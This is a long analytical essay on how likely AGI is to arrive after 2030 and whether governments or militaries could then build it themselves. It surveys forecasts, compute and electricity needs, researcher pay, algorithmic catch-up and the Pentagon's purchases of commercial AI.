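# Could governments and militaries build AGI if it arrives after 2030?

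## What is the question, and how likely is AGI after 2030?

If artificial general intelligence (AGI) first arrives after 2030, governments may by then have caught up with the private companies that lead AI today. They might then build AGI themselves, particularly their defence organisations.

Siméon Campos made this argument in 2022, when forecasts of AGI in the 2030s or later were common. By late 2026, many forecasters expected AGI before 2030. We can no longer assume that AGI will arrive later, so we need to estimate how likely that is before asking what a government could do with the time.

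### The basic terms

AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, uses almost the same threshold but limits it to economically useful work. The threshold is vague. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought in early 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers will all agree that they have passed through it once they are above it, but they may never agree on when they entered. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the best models of the time already qualified as AGI. If so, the question of whether AGI will arrive after 2030 is already settled. Most forecasters use stricter definitions, but these differ, so a forecast date means little unless the forecaster specifies the milestone.

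A frontier model starts as a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, engineers use many thousands of specialised chips to run trillions of words of text and code through the network, adjusting the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment. In reinforcement learning, they then give the model tasks such as programming problems, score its attempts, and adjust the parameters to favour whatever scored well. After training, they can improve its results further by letting it compute for longer on each question, and by connecting it to software tools so that it can work as an agent. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts these four techniques as the drivers of progress and finds that all of them are still working.

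A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The leading ones today are private companies, largely because of the cost. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Companies can raise this much because they sell access to their models and investors expect the next model to sell better. A ministry has no such product to sell and depends on a budget that a legislature approves.

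Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of text fragments in the training data, so a model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion fragments takes about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Estimates that Negele and colleagues collected up to November 2025 put annual growth at about fivefold for training compute and threefold for algorithmic efficiency. Together, these imply that "effective compute", the compute that older methods would need to match a new training run, grew roughly fifteenfold a year.

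### Building, controlling and buying

A government builds AGI if it runs the project, which means it decides when training starts and stops and acquires the model at the end. The engineers may be civil servants, soldiers or contractors. A government controls AGI if it leaves the training to a company but constrains what the company does through licences, security rules, contract terms or pressure. It buys AGI if it pays for access to a model that a company would probably have trained anyway. Some cases are harder to classify. A government that takes over the management of a company has moved from controlling to building. A defence ministry that pays for a special version of a commercial model is still buying, even if that version is secret.

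The arrival date of AGI matters far more for whether a government can build it than for whether it can buy or control it. A government can sign a purchase contract or write security rules fairly quickly, whatever the state of its own laboratories. Building AGI takes data centres, electricity, chips and people who know how to manage a very large training run, and a state that lacks these needs years to get them. Buying and controlling AGI are still relevant because a government might prefer them to building, or use them as steps towards its own project.

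### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

One of the shortest forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Roughly, this is the point at which a company would rather work with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. AGI is a lower bar, so it would come at the same time or sooner.

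The largest reason for the update was a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speed-up a less than 4% chance of happening by November. They then projected forward in several ways. Extending recent progress in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher in the second half of 2027; extrapolating from developers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028; and their full model, when forced to match the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027.

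Other forecasts have also moved earlier. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, a November article for the news site Defense One, that the forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had earlier given a median of 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and would be surprised but not shocked if there were nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

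Some forecasts still put AGI after 2030. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has a question on AGI with nearly 2,000 responses. As of February 2026, those forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts. In early 2026, Ord's median was 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years away.

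An interval that wide is still an answer, because a timeline is a probability distribution, with some chance attached to every year. The median is the date by which half of the probability has fallen, and how much of the other half falls after 2030 depends on the shape of the distribution. In the simplest case, AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already arrived. If the median is *m* years away, the chance that AGI has still not arrived after *t* years is then 2^(−t/m). Over the four years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, a median at the end of 2027 leaves a 1 in 16 chance that AGI arrives after 2030, and a median at the end of 2028 leaves a 1 in 4 chance.

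Most published distributions have a longer tail than this. If AGI fails to appear when current methods should have produced it, that is evidence that something is missing, and the chance for each following year drops. The most likely year can therefore come well before the median. For *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose 2027 because it was their most likely year, although their medians were later. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's curve for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance of a wait beyond 25 years. He has since moved to much earlier dates, as one of the forecasters behind the November update.

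The table shows the probability each forecast leaves for AGI arriving after 2030. The last column is calculated from the published figures. The calculations for the AI Futures Project and Sentinel assume the same chance every year, and the one for Sentinel also treats the end of 2028 as a median.

| Forecast | Made | Milestone | Published figure | Left for after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | 2–18% |
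| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | About 25% |
| Metaculus (80,000 Hours) | February 2026 | AGI, on four conditions | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | 50–75% |
| Ord (Forethought) | Early 2026 | AI with transformative effects | About 1 in 5 within five years | About 80% |
| Survey of AI researchers (80,000 Hours) | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 25% by the early 2030s, 50% by 2047 | 75% or more |

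Much of the spread comes from when the forecasts were made. The Metaculus, Ord and survey figures all predate the METR report, and the same people might answer differently now. Forecasters' track record is also evidence against late dates. Todd found that over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters (people with the best records in predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, by a little.

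But the short forecasts are not steady either. The Metaculus dates moved two years later over the year to February 2026. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported hardly any change in August, but by November the group had made its large jump. Since one report can move these forecasts so far, they could also move back.

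Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, raises a more specific objection to the November update, which is that METR measured only the automation of AI research. Going from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every field is a further step, and the one that people with long timelines have always doubted. It may require data from outside AI research, such as records of how skilled people handle vague tasks with no clear right answer, and faster AI research does not by itself supply that data. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but does not claim to have settled the matter, and also suspects that a larger supply of compute for experiments explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, is also sceptical about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI.

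Someone who accepts the November evidence could reasonably put the chance of AGI arriving after 2030 at between one in ten and one in three, but anyone who finds Tadepalli's bottleneck convincing should put it much higher. People who have revised their forecasts now think AGI is less likely to arrive after 2030 than before, though a late arrival is still quite possible.

### What could push arrival past 2030

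**Limits on chips, power or money.** Suppose that at recent rates AGI would arrive at the end of 2028, after two more years in which effective compute grows 225-fold (15 × 15). If training compute only doubled each year, while methods kept improving threefold, the same growth would take three years and AGI would arrive at the end of 2029. If training compute stopped growing, it would take almost five years and AGI would arrive in late 2031. Delaying AGI from 2028 until after 2030 would therefore require training compute to nearly stop growing. This estimate is crude, because researchers need compute to test new methods, so a halt would slow algorithmic progress too, while AI's own help with research would speed it up.

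Outside observers would see such a limit as finished data centres waiting for a grid connection, or as successive models trained at about the same scale. A funding limit would probably come faster. Investors would lose patience with the gap between spending and revenue, and the most indebted developers would fail or sell themselves. Ord imagines a world of 2035 in which a burst bubble has removed the early leaders and other companies have replaced them. However, a crash would not prove that AGI is far off. Negele and colleagues note the view that AI could follow the internet, which changed society despite the dotcom crash. In late 2025, they judged that the evidence did not suggest a sharp slowdown before 2030.

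**A need for new methods.** In this scenario, funding continues and models keep improving at work with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, but not enough at work that depends on experience, tacit knowledge or long planning. Negele and colleagues described this unevenness in the models of 2025. The clearest sign would be that companies still need people for most other office work several years after AI has taken over most AI research. Progress would then depend on a new idea, and it is hard to predict when one will come. Ord observes that nine years before the essay there were no large language models and no transformers, the network design behind them, so the leading technique of 2035 may be one that nobody uses today.

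AGI could also arrive late because of **a deliberate slowdown or a treaty**. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause and governments then to reach an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher (make it reliably pursue the aims its developers intend). Mowshowitz expects timelines to lengthen if the laboratories or governments act together. A slowdown might begin with the leading companies agreeing to pace their releases, and later lead to legal caps on the size of training runs, with inspectors in data centres. Public anger could cause a slowdown as easily as expert advice could. Ord thinks that by 2035 AI might have pushed unemployment into double digits, which would change what regulation is politically possible. In this case, developers could be technically able to build AGI for years before anyone was allowed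 to.

**War or a broken chip supply.** Taiwan is the West's largest source of chips, and Ord lists a Chinese invasion of the island among the events that may have happened by 2035. Losing Taiwan's factories would hit almost every developer at once. Existing data centres would keep running, but few new chips would arrive to expand them, and training compute could almost stop growing within months. Trade restrictions can do similar damage on a smaller scale. In November 2026 Nvidia, which had already stopped selling AI chips to China, halted shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the United States tightened its rules (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). Such restrictions slow only some countries, and their effect may fade over a decade because they give China a reason to build its own chip industry.

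## Why might a later date let governments take the lead?

The argument comes from *AGI Timelines in Governance*, published in December 2022 by Siméon Campos, who supplied the ideas, and Amber Dawn Ace, who wrote them up. The paper is mainly about how people worried about AI should spend their time, and only a few lines concern governments. Campos and Ace chose 2030 as an easily remembered dividing line between AGI arriving in 5–10 years and AGI taking 15–20 years or more.

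Campos and Ace were 85% confident that if AGI came before 2030, an organisation already trying to build it would get there first, probably one of fewer than 15 companies. Their reason was that the staff of a leading developer have built up internal software libraries and tricks over years, and a newcomer starting from nothing is unlikely to reproduce these in a couple of years. Campos and Ace expected little from governments in that time, because public opinion takes years to shift and politicians rarely act before it does.

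If AGI arrives later, governments would have more time to realise how powerful it is and then learn how to build it.

### What the forecasts mean

Campos and Ace gave an 80% chance that some governments will be in the race to build AGI if it arrives after 2030, and a 90% chance that more companies will be. They thought there could be more than 50 companies by 2030. But they gave no probability that a government builds AGI first, and wrote only that it was possible.

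They were also 85% confident that China is more likely to lead if AGI comes after 2030 than if it comes before. The 85% applies only to the comparison. Someone who gives China a 5% chance of leading in the early case and a 10% chance in the late case can be certain that the comparison holds and still expect China to lose. One reader took the figure to mean that China would be well ahead within seven years, and Campos explained that it didn't. The forecast for China's actual position is much lower, a 35% chance that Chinese companies catch up with Western ones by 2035. Another reader objected that "more likely" is not much use without knowing how much more, which seems right.

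### The argument in four premises

Campos and Ace did not lay out their reasoning step by step. For a government to take the lead, four things have to be true:

1. Governments recognise how valuable AGI would be.
2. They choose to build it, rather than buy it or regulate the companies that build it.
3. An outsider can acquire the know-how within years.
4. The leading companies do not extend their lead in the meantime.

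The 80% forecast requires only two of the conditions, recognition and a decision to build. Taking the lead requires all four, so moderate doubts about each add up. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be 41%.

### Would governments want to build it?

Governments recognised the value of AGI sooner than Campos expected. In late 2022, Campos reported that very few people at a recent AI conference had heard of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. By September 2025, security scholars were writing about AGI as a contest between states in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). They disagreed about how much a state would gain from AGI. James Fearon argued there that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers, which gives a nuclear-armed state less reason to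 race.

Campos expected governments that recognized AGI's importance to build it, and gave even odds that President Macron would already be racing to do so if he deeply understood what AGI would change. The Pentagon, however, first responded by buying AI from private companies. In July 2025 it signed agreements with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI workflows for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). A year later its AI portal, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In August 2026 the department added Grok and ChatGPT to the portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

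A large customer can also shape what it buys. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, used records from a freedom-of-information lawsuit to show that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would seldom decline a request. As long as suppliers agree to such terms, a ministry has little reason to spend years building its own model. Military importance alone also does not lead to a state project. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* gives the example of electricity, which spread through private enterprise even though every army depends on it.

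The stronger argument for governments building AGI is that they might come to see it as a threat comparable to advanced weapons, which they do not let companies sell freely. They might then ban private development and become the only builders left. A supplier's refusal to do some military task could also push them toward building AGI themselves. A later arrival date leaves more time for either to happen, but it does not by itself give governments a reason to build.

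### Could an outsider learn how?

Money can buy hardware more easily than know-how, so a government's prospects depend partly on how much each contributes to a model's performance. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimated this from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used training compute, release period and developer to explain each model's score on a broad test called MMLU-Pro. A company's "secret sauce" is the amount by which its models consistently beat what their compute and release date would predict. Among smaller models, some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. At the frontier, however, compute explained 80–90% of performance, which is encouraging for states that can afford a lot of hardware.

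More recent evidence is less encouraging. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan's finding conflicts less than it seems to with that of Mertens and colleagues, whose data end in early 2025. They also calculate compute from a model's size and the amount of its training data, which probably misses much of the reinforcement learning that has become important since.

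In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong worried that such modest training runs put dangerous AI within reach of actors with little compute. Another user replied that "most" models may not include the strongest ones, which could have used more. Low compute requirements help an outsider only if it has the methods, which companies guard closely. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks that rivals could not easily discover this information on their own.

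Some methods are also hard to discover on small machines. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations pay off only in large training runs. In his hypothetical example, a design that uses only part of the network for each fragment of text makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Davidson was asking how fast AI could improve itself, but a newcomer faces the same problem. A ministry testing this design on a small cluster might well discard it. It would need a large cluster before it could learn many of these methods, so the delay in getting the cluster and the delay in learning the methods would partly add together.

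The quickest way to acquire know-how is to hire people who have it. Campos and Ace noted that new companies founded by senior researchers from the leading laboratories could probably reach the state of the art in at least one area. Governments find such people hard to recruit. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, calls workforce the biggest hurdle to government-built AI and rejects the idea that higher pay would solve the problem. Lockwood's *The national security case for public AI* goes further and denies that the public sector could create its own version of what the industry has collectively built. These are one specialist's opinions, but recruitment is the weak point in the plan. A state might learn what it needs in a few years if it could bring over whole teams from a leading company, but probably not if it relied on ordinary civil service recruitment.

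### Would the leaders stay ahead?

There is a theoretical argument that followers catch up. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leader whose spending on compute grows 3.57-fold a year with a "meek" developer whose budget never grows. Both benefit from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold), so the meek developer's effective compute still grows about fourfold a year, against the leader's fourteenfold. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls with effective compute *C*:

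L(C) = A·C^(−α) + L₀, with α ≈ 0.155

Both developers approach the same floor, L₀, so the gap between them widens at first and then closes. With these numbers, the gap peaks after a little over three years and falls to half its peak about nine years after the start. It peaks around year ten with an older estimate of α, 0.057.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) showed in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same group, that this conclusion depends on how performance is measured. If a measure has a ceiling, as a percentage score does, the gap always closes eventually. If it has no ceiling, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than log log *C*, where *C* is compute. Squaring the compute raises log log *C* by only a constant. For a measure that grows with log *C*, the leader's advantage grows every year. They give the example of two software engineers. One checks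 the AI's work every few hours and cares only how often it succeeds, so a cheap model will eventually be good enough. The other wants the AI to handle ever longer tasks alone, and will always want the biggest model.

AGI is defined by human performance, which is a fixed standard, so a follower that keeps improving will eventually reach it, though not necessarily first. Military advantage also depends on being better than the opponent, so a lead may keep its value there. Gundlach and colleagues themselves warn that loss may be a poor guide to relative performance in competitive settings.

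Meanwhile, the leading companies have been speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April. METR found that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier pace, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. If AI does more and more of the research, the company with the best AI will also have the best researchers, and followers will have to speed up just to keep the gap from widening.

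Outsiders may also underestimate how far ahead AI companies are. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* that Anthropic had three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scored well above its best public one. A government that matched the best public models would still be behind.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the leaders are likely to extend their lead, but it also makes a late arrival less likely. If AI research keeps accelerating, AGI will probably arrive before 2030. So if it still hasn't arrived in 2031, the acceleration has probably stalled or someone has stopped it.

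### Why the reason for the delay matters

Companies would get the extra years too, which is an obvious objection to Campos and Ace. Suppose a government starts three years behind companies whose effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, the rate Negele and colleagues estimate. To catch up in six years, it would have to increase its own effective compute 58-fold a year. If the companies' training compute stopped growing and only their algorithms improved, at threefold a year, the government would need about twelvefold a year. Extra time therefore does little for the government unless the companies slow down and it does not. Whether that happens depends on what delayed AGI.

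A loss of investor confidence, a risk that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also raises, would probably help governments most. A defence ministry does not need to make a return on its models, so it could keep spending through a crash, when chips would be cheaper and researchers easier to hire.

A shortage of chips or electricity would help governments less, since a state project needs them too, although a government can give itself priority. If AGI needs a new method, some of the techniques companies have accumulated would become less useful, and a newcomer could start less far behind. But a government would still have to find the method or copy it quickly, and companies with large research staffs and idle data centres would be trying to do the same.

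A deliberate slowdown could benefit governments. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on measures such as loss, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but pointed out drawbacks of using loss. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. If companies stopped at a limit and governments did not, even a slow state project could catch up. But voluntary limits would probably not hold past 2030 unless governments enforced them, and companies would then have good reason to demand that state laboratories obey the same rules.

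### Do governments need to catch up at all?

A government might take over what a company has built. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that current US law appears sufficient for the government to take control of AGI as a military technology, and that informal monitoring and steering could grow as AGI gets closer. If so, the government could let companies develop most of the technology and step in late, whatever the year. *Will the US government control the first AGI* gives a naive historical base rate of 28% for US government control, but warns that this figure ignores everything particular to AI.

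The argument that a later date could let governments take the lead has a serious problem in the United States, where the government could take over a leading developer. That option makes the arrival date much less important. The problem matters less for most other countries, which have no leading developer to take over and would have to catch up, buy access or do without.

One reader of the 2022 post suggested that AI might develop as cyber weapons did. In the 1990s and 2000s, people expected the private sector to lead in cyber conflict. Private groups do much of the work, with defence contractors doing it in the United States and criminals in some other countries. But states fund, regulate and direct much of it, and the reader held them responsible for the largest attacks. The reader thought the same could happen with AI before 2030, without anything like the Apollo programme.

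It can be hard to tell state actors from private ones. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) attributes the most destructive attack of 2017 to a "Russia-backed cybercriminal group", but American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over it. The comparison with AI also has limits. A small team can write a cyber weapon, and states have great power over suppliers of offensive tools because they are the main lawful buyers. AI companies have many other customers and can more easily refuse a ministry.

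Even so, the reader's view fits 2026 better than Campos and Ace's. Governments noticed AGI years before 2030, and mostly became customers and regulators of AI companies. The European Union's AI Act, still a draft when the reader cited it as a sign of what governments would do, is now law, and the United States restricts where companies may sell AI chips. Campos's suggested test of deeper involvement was whether a government spent more than a billion dollars in one year on work with a laboratory to speed up AGI research. The Pentagon's agreements of July 2025 aimed instead to put existing companies' AI to military use.

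## What would a state have to catch up in, and how fast could it do so?

In 2019 the most powerful AI supercomputer, Summit, belonged to the US Department of Energy. By March 2025 the most powerful one belonged to a company, xAI, and the largest known publicly owned machine had 22% of its performance. A government that decided to build AGI would have to reverse this trend. It would also need electricity, researchers, data and methods that companies keep secret, and some of these are much easier to get than others.

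### Computing power

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the source of the comparison between Summit and its successors, compiles data on about 500 machines. The share of total performance owned by companies rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The performance of the best public machines grew 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for the best company machines. The data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI computing power, but governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the real public share is probably even smaller.

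Computing power is usually compared in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The largest public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has the computing power of about 44,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025: about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The error bars are wide, but even the smallest of these fleets has about 14 times the computing power of El Capitan. OpenAI's fleet quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

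A government could rent chips from cloud companies, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The top laboratories together probably used less than half of the world total, which leaves a large pool of chips outside the laboratories, nearly all of it controlled by American companies. Other governments own less hardware than the term "sovereign AI" suggests. Nvidia uses the term for projects that non-US governments support, which made up about 15% of its AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies own most of the hardware.

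### Money and electricity

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their spending in the third quarter was 84% higher than a year earlier. For comparison, the US Defense Department's budget for fiscal year 2025 was about $850 billion, including about $140 billion for research, development and testing.

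A single leading developer is a better yardstick for what a state would have to spend than the four companies, because much of their investment serves cloud customers, advertising and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That is about 6% of the American defence budget, so the United States could afford it if Congress agreed. Britain could not afford it, since it spends about £60 billion a year on its entire armed forces.

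Electricity takes longer to arrange than money. OpenAI's computing capacity drew about 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW two years later. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if the trends up to 2025 continue, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will need 9 GW, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. They expect power to be the main constraint on growth, ahead of chips or money. Data centres of all kinds used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023. A projection for the Department of Energy, cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*, has that share rising to 6.7–12% by 2028. The same page cites a Gallup survey in which 71% of American adults opposed AI data centres in their area. A government has some advantages over a company in securing sites and power, because it can build on military land and move its own orders for turbines and transformers to the front of the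 queue.

### Researchers, methods and data

The main US civil service pay scale is capped at a little below $200,000 a year. In 2025, press reports described offers from Meta of more than $100 million to individual AI researchers. National laboratories and defence contractors can pay above the civil service scale, but few could come close to matching those offers.

Secrecy rules further shrink the pool of researchers a state can hire. The United States normally gives security clearances only to citizens, but many researchers at its leading laboratories are foreign nationals. Background checks can also take months. A project could keep most of its research unclassified and clear only the people who handle the final model, but it would give up much of the secrecy that a defence ministry probably wanted. A government can change these rules more easily than it can match Meta's pay.

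These researchers know much more than how to run one large training job. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes figures that Kaplan released in December. Three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same loss after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Most of the improvement therefore came from later stages of training, mainly reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 model but scored 12 points lower. The two companies measure loss on different data, so comparisons between them are rough, but a newcomer who had copied only the pretraining at either company would have missed much of what made its models capable.

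Data may be a smaller obstacle than methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimated how much of the gain in efficiency between 2019 and 2025 came from better text collections and how much from better model designs. They took a published model design and a public text collection from each year, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. Anyone, including a government, can download those collections.

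If the two gains multiply, the combined gain is about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year. That is slower than most estimates of progress at the frontier. The experiments were small and covered only pretraining, which may explain the difference. Another possible reason is that companies have kept the best methods and data to themselves. Their private material includes practice tasks for reinforcement learning, solutions written by paid experts and records of how customers use the models. A defence organisation has private data too, such as intelligence reports and satellite images, but these would help more with military tasks than with general ability.

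### What could a national project do?

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, July 2025) estimates that the United States could manage a training run of up to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 if it treated AI as it once treated the atomic bomb or the Moon landing. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and it would come two years earlier than the existing trend implies.

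Berg and Ho assumed that the government would start the project, pool the private sector's chips, and spend the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. That share was 0.4% for the Manhattan Project, or about $122 billion in today's economy, and 0.8% for Apollo, or $244 billion. They used the Apollo figure for three years, set aside a fifth for costs other than hardware, and assumed that performance per dollar would improve 1.3-fold a year. Running the resulting chips for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. As a check, they also projected Nvidia's American sales, which gave 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure lies between the two FLOP estimates.

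Such a project would need 7.4 GW of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho considered the hardest case, in which all of that power is needed at one site. Power plants above 3 GW have usually taken about five years to build. But companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could direct much of it to the project under the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first. Berg and Ho concluded that chips would run short before power did.

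Nearly a year and a half later, the United States has not pooled the companies' chips, although it has started the Genesis Mission, a programme for AI in science. Meanwhile, the companies have bought hardware on the scale of a national project on their own. The four large investors' 2026 spending is about three times the Apollo figure, though it includes spending outside the United States and on things other than AI. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, cites July data from Epoch AI showing that the largest sites had about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's AI computing power. That implies a world total of about 44 million. The January count was just over 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), but a difference in method probably explains part of the increase. If the United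 States has three-quarters of the July total, the share found in Pilz and colleagues' data, it already has more than the 27 million chips that Berg and Ho expected it to need.

Training runs have not grown to match. As of July 2026, the largest known run was still the one for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The projected national run, at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, would be 400 times larger. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in mid-2025, they would reach that size in early 2029.

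Companies use their chips for more than final training runs. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve customers and most of its 2024 research compute for experiments. A state project without customers could put far more of its hardware into one final run, but this may not be wise. Berg and Ho warned that a run of this size needs a series of trial runs first, which take time however many chips are available.

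### What narrows the gap

A latecomer benefits when the compute needed for a given capability falls. The best-known recent estimate is from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, and then described each model by

capability = k · ln(training compute) + b

Here *k* is how much capability extra compute adds, and *b* is the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family differ in size but use the same methods. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability with about six times less compute each year (exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6). At that rate, a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train could be matched two years later with about 1.4 × 10²⁵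 FLOP.

The estimate is very uncertain. The three Llama families give different values of *k*, and the full range runs from no gain to a 50-fold gain each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher estimate for followers, of 16 to 60 times a year. It tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. This result depends heavily on a few starting points, including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. These were probably trained with a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods, so later models could match them with much less. A government aiming to match a very efficient model should expect the compute it needs to fall more slowly.

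These savings go to whoever knows the new methods, but a government that doesn't know them can still get much of the benefit by starting from other people's models.

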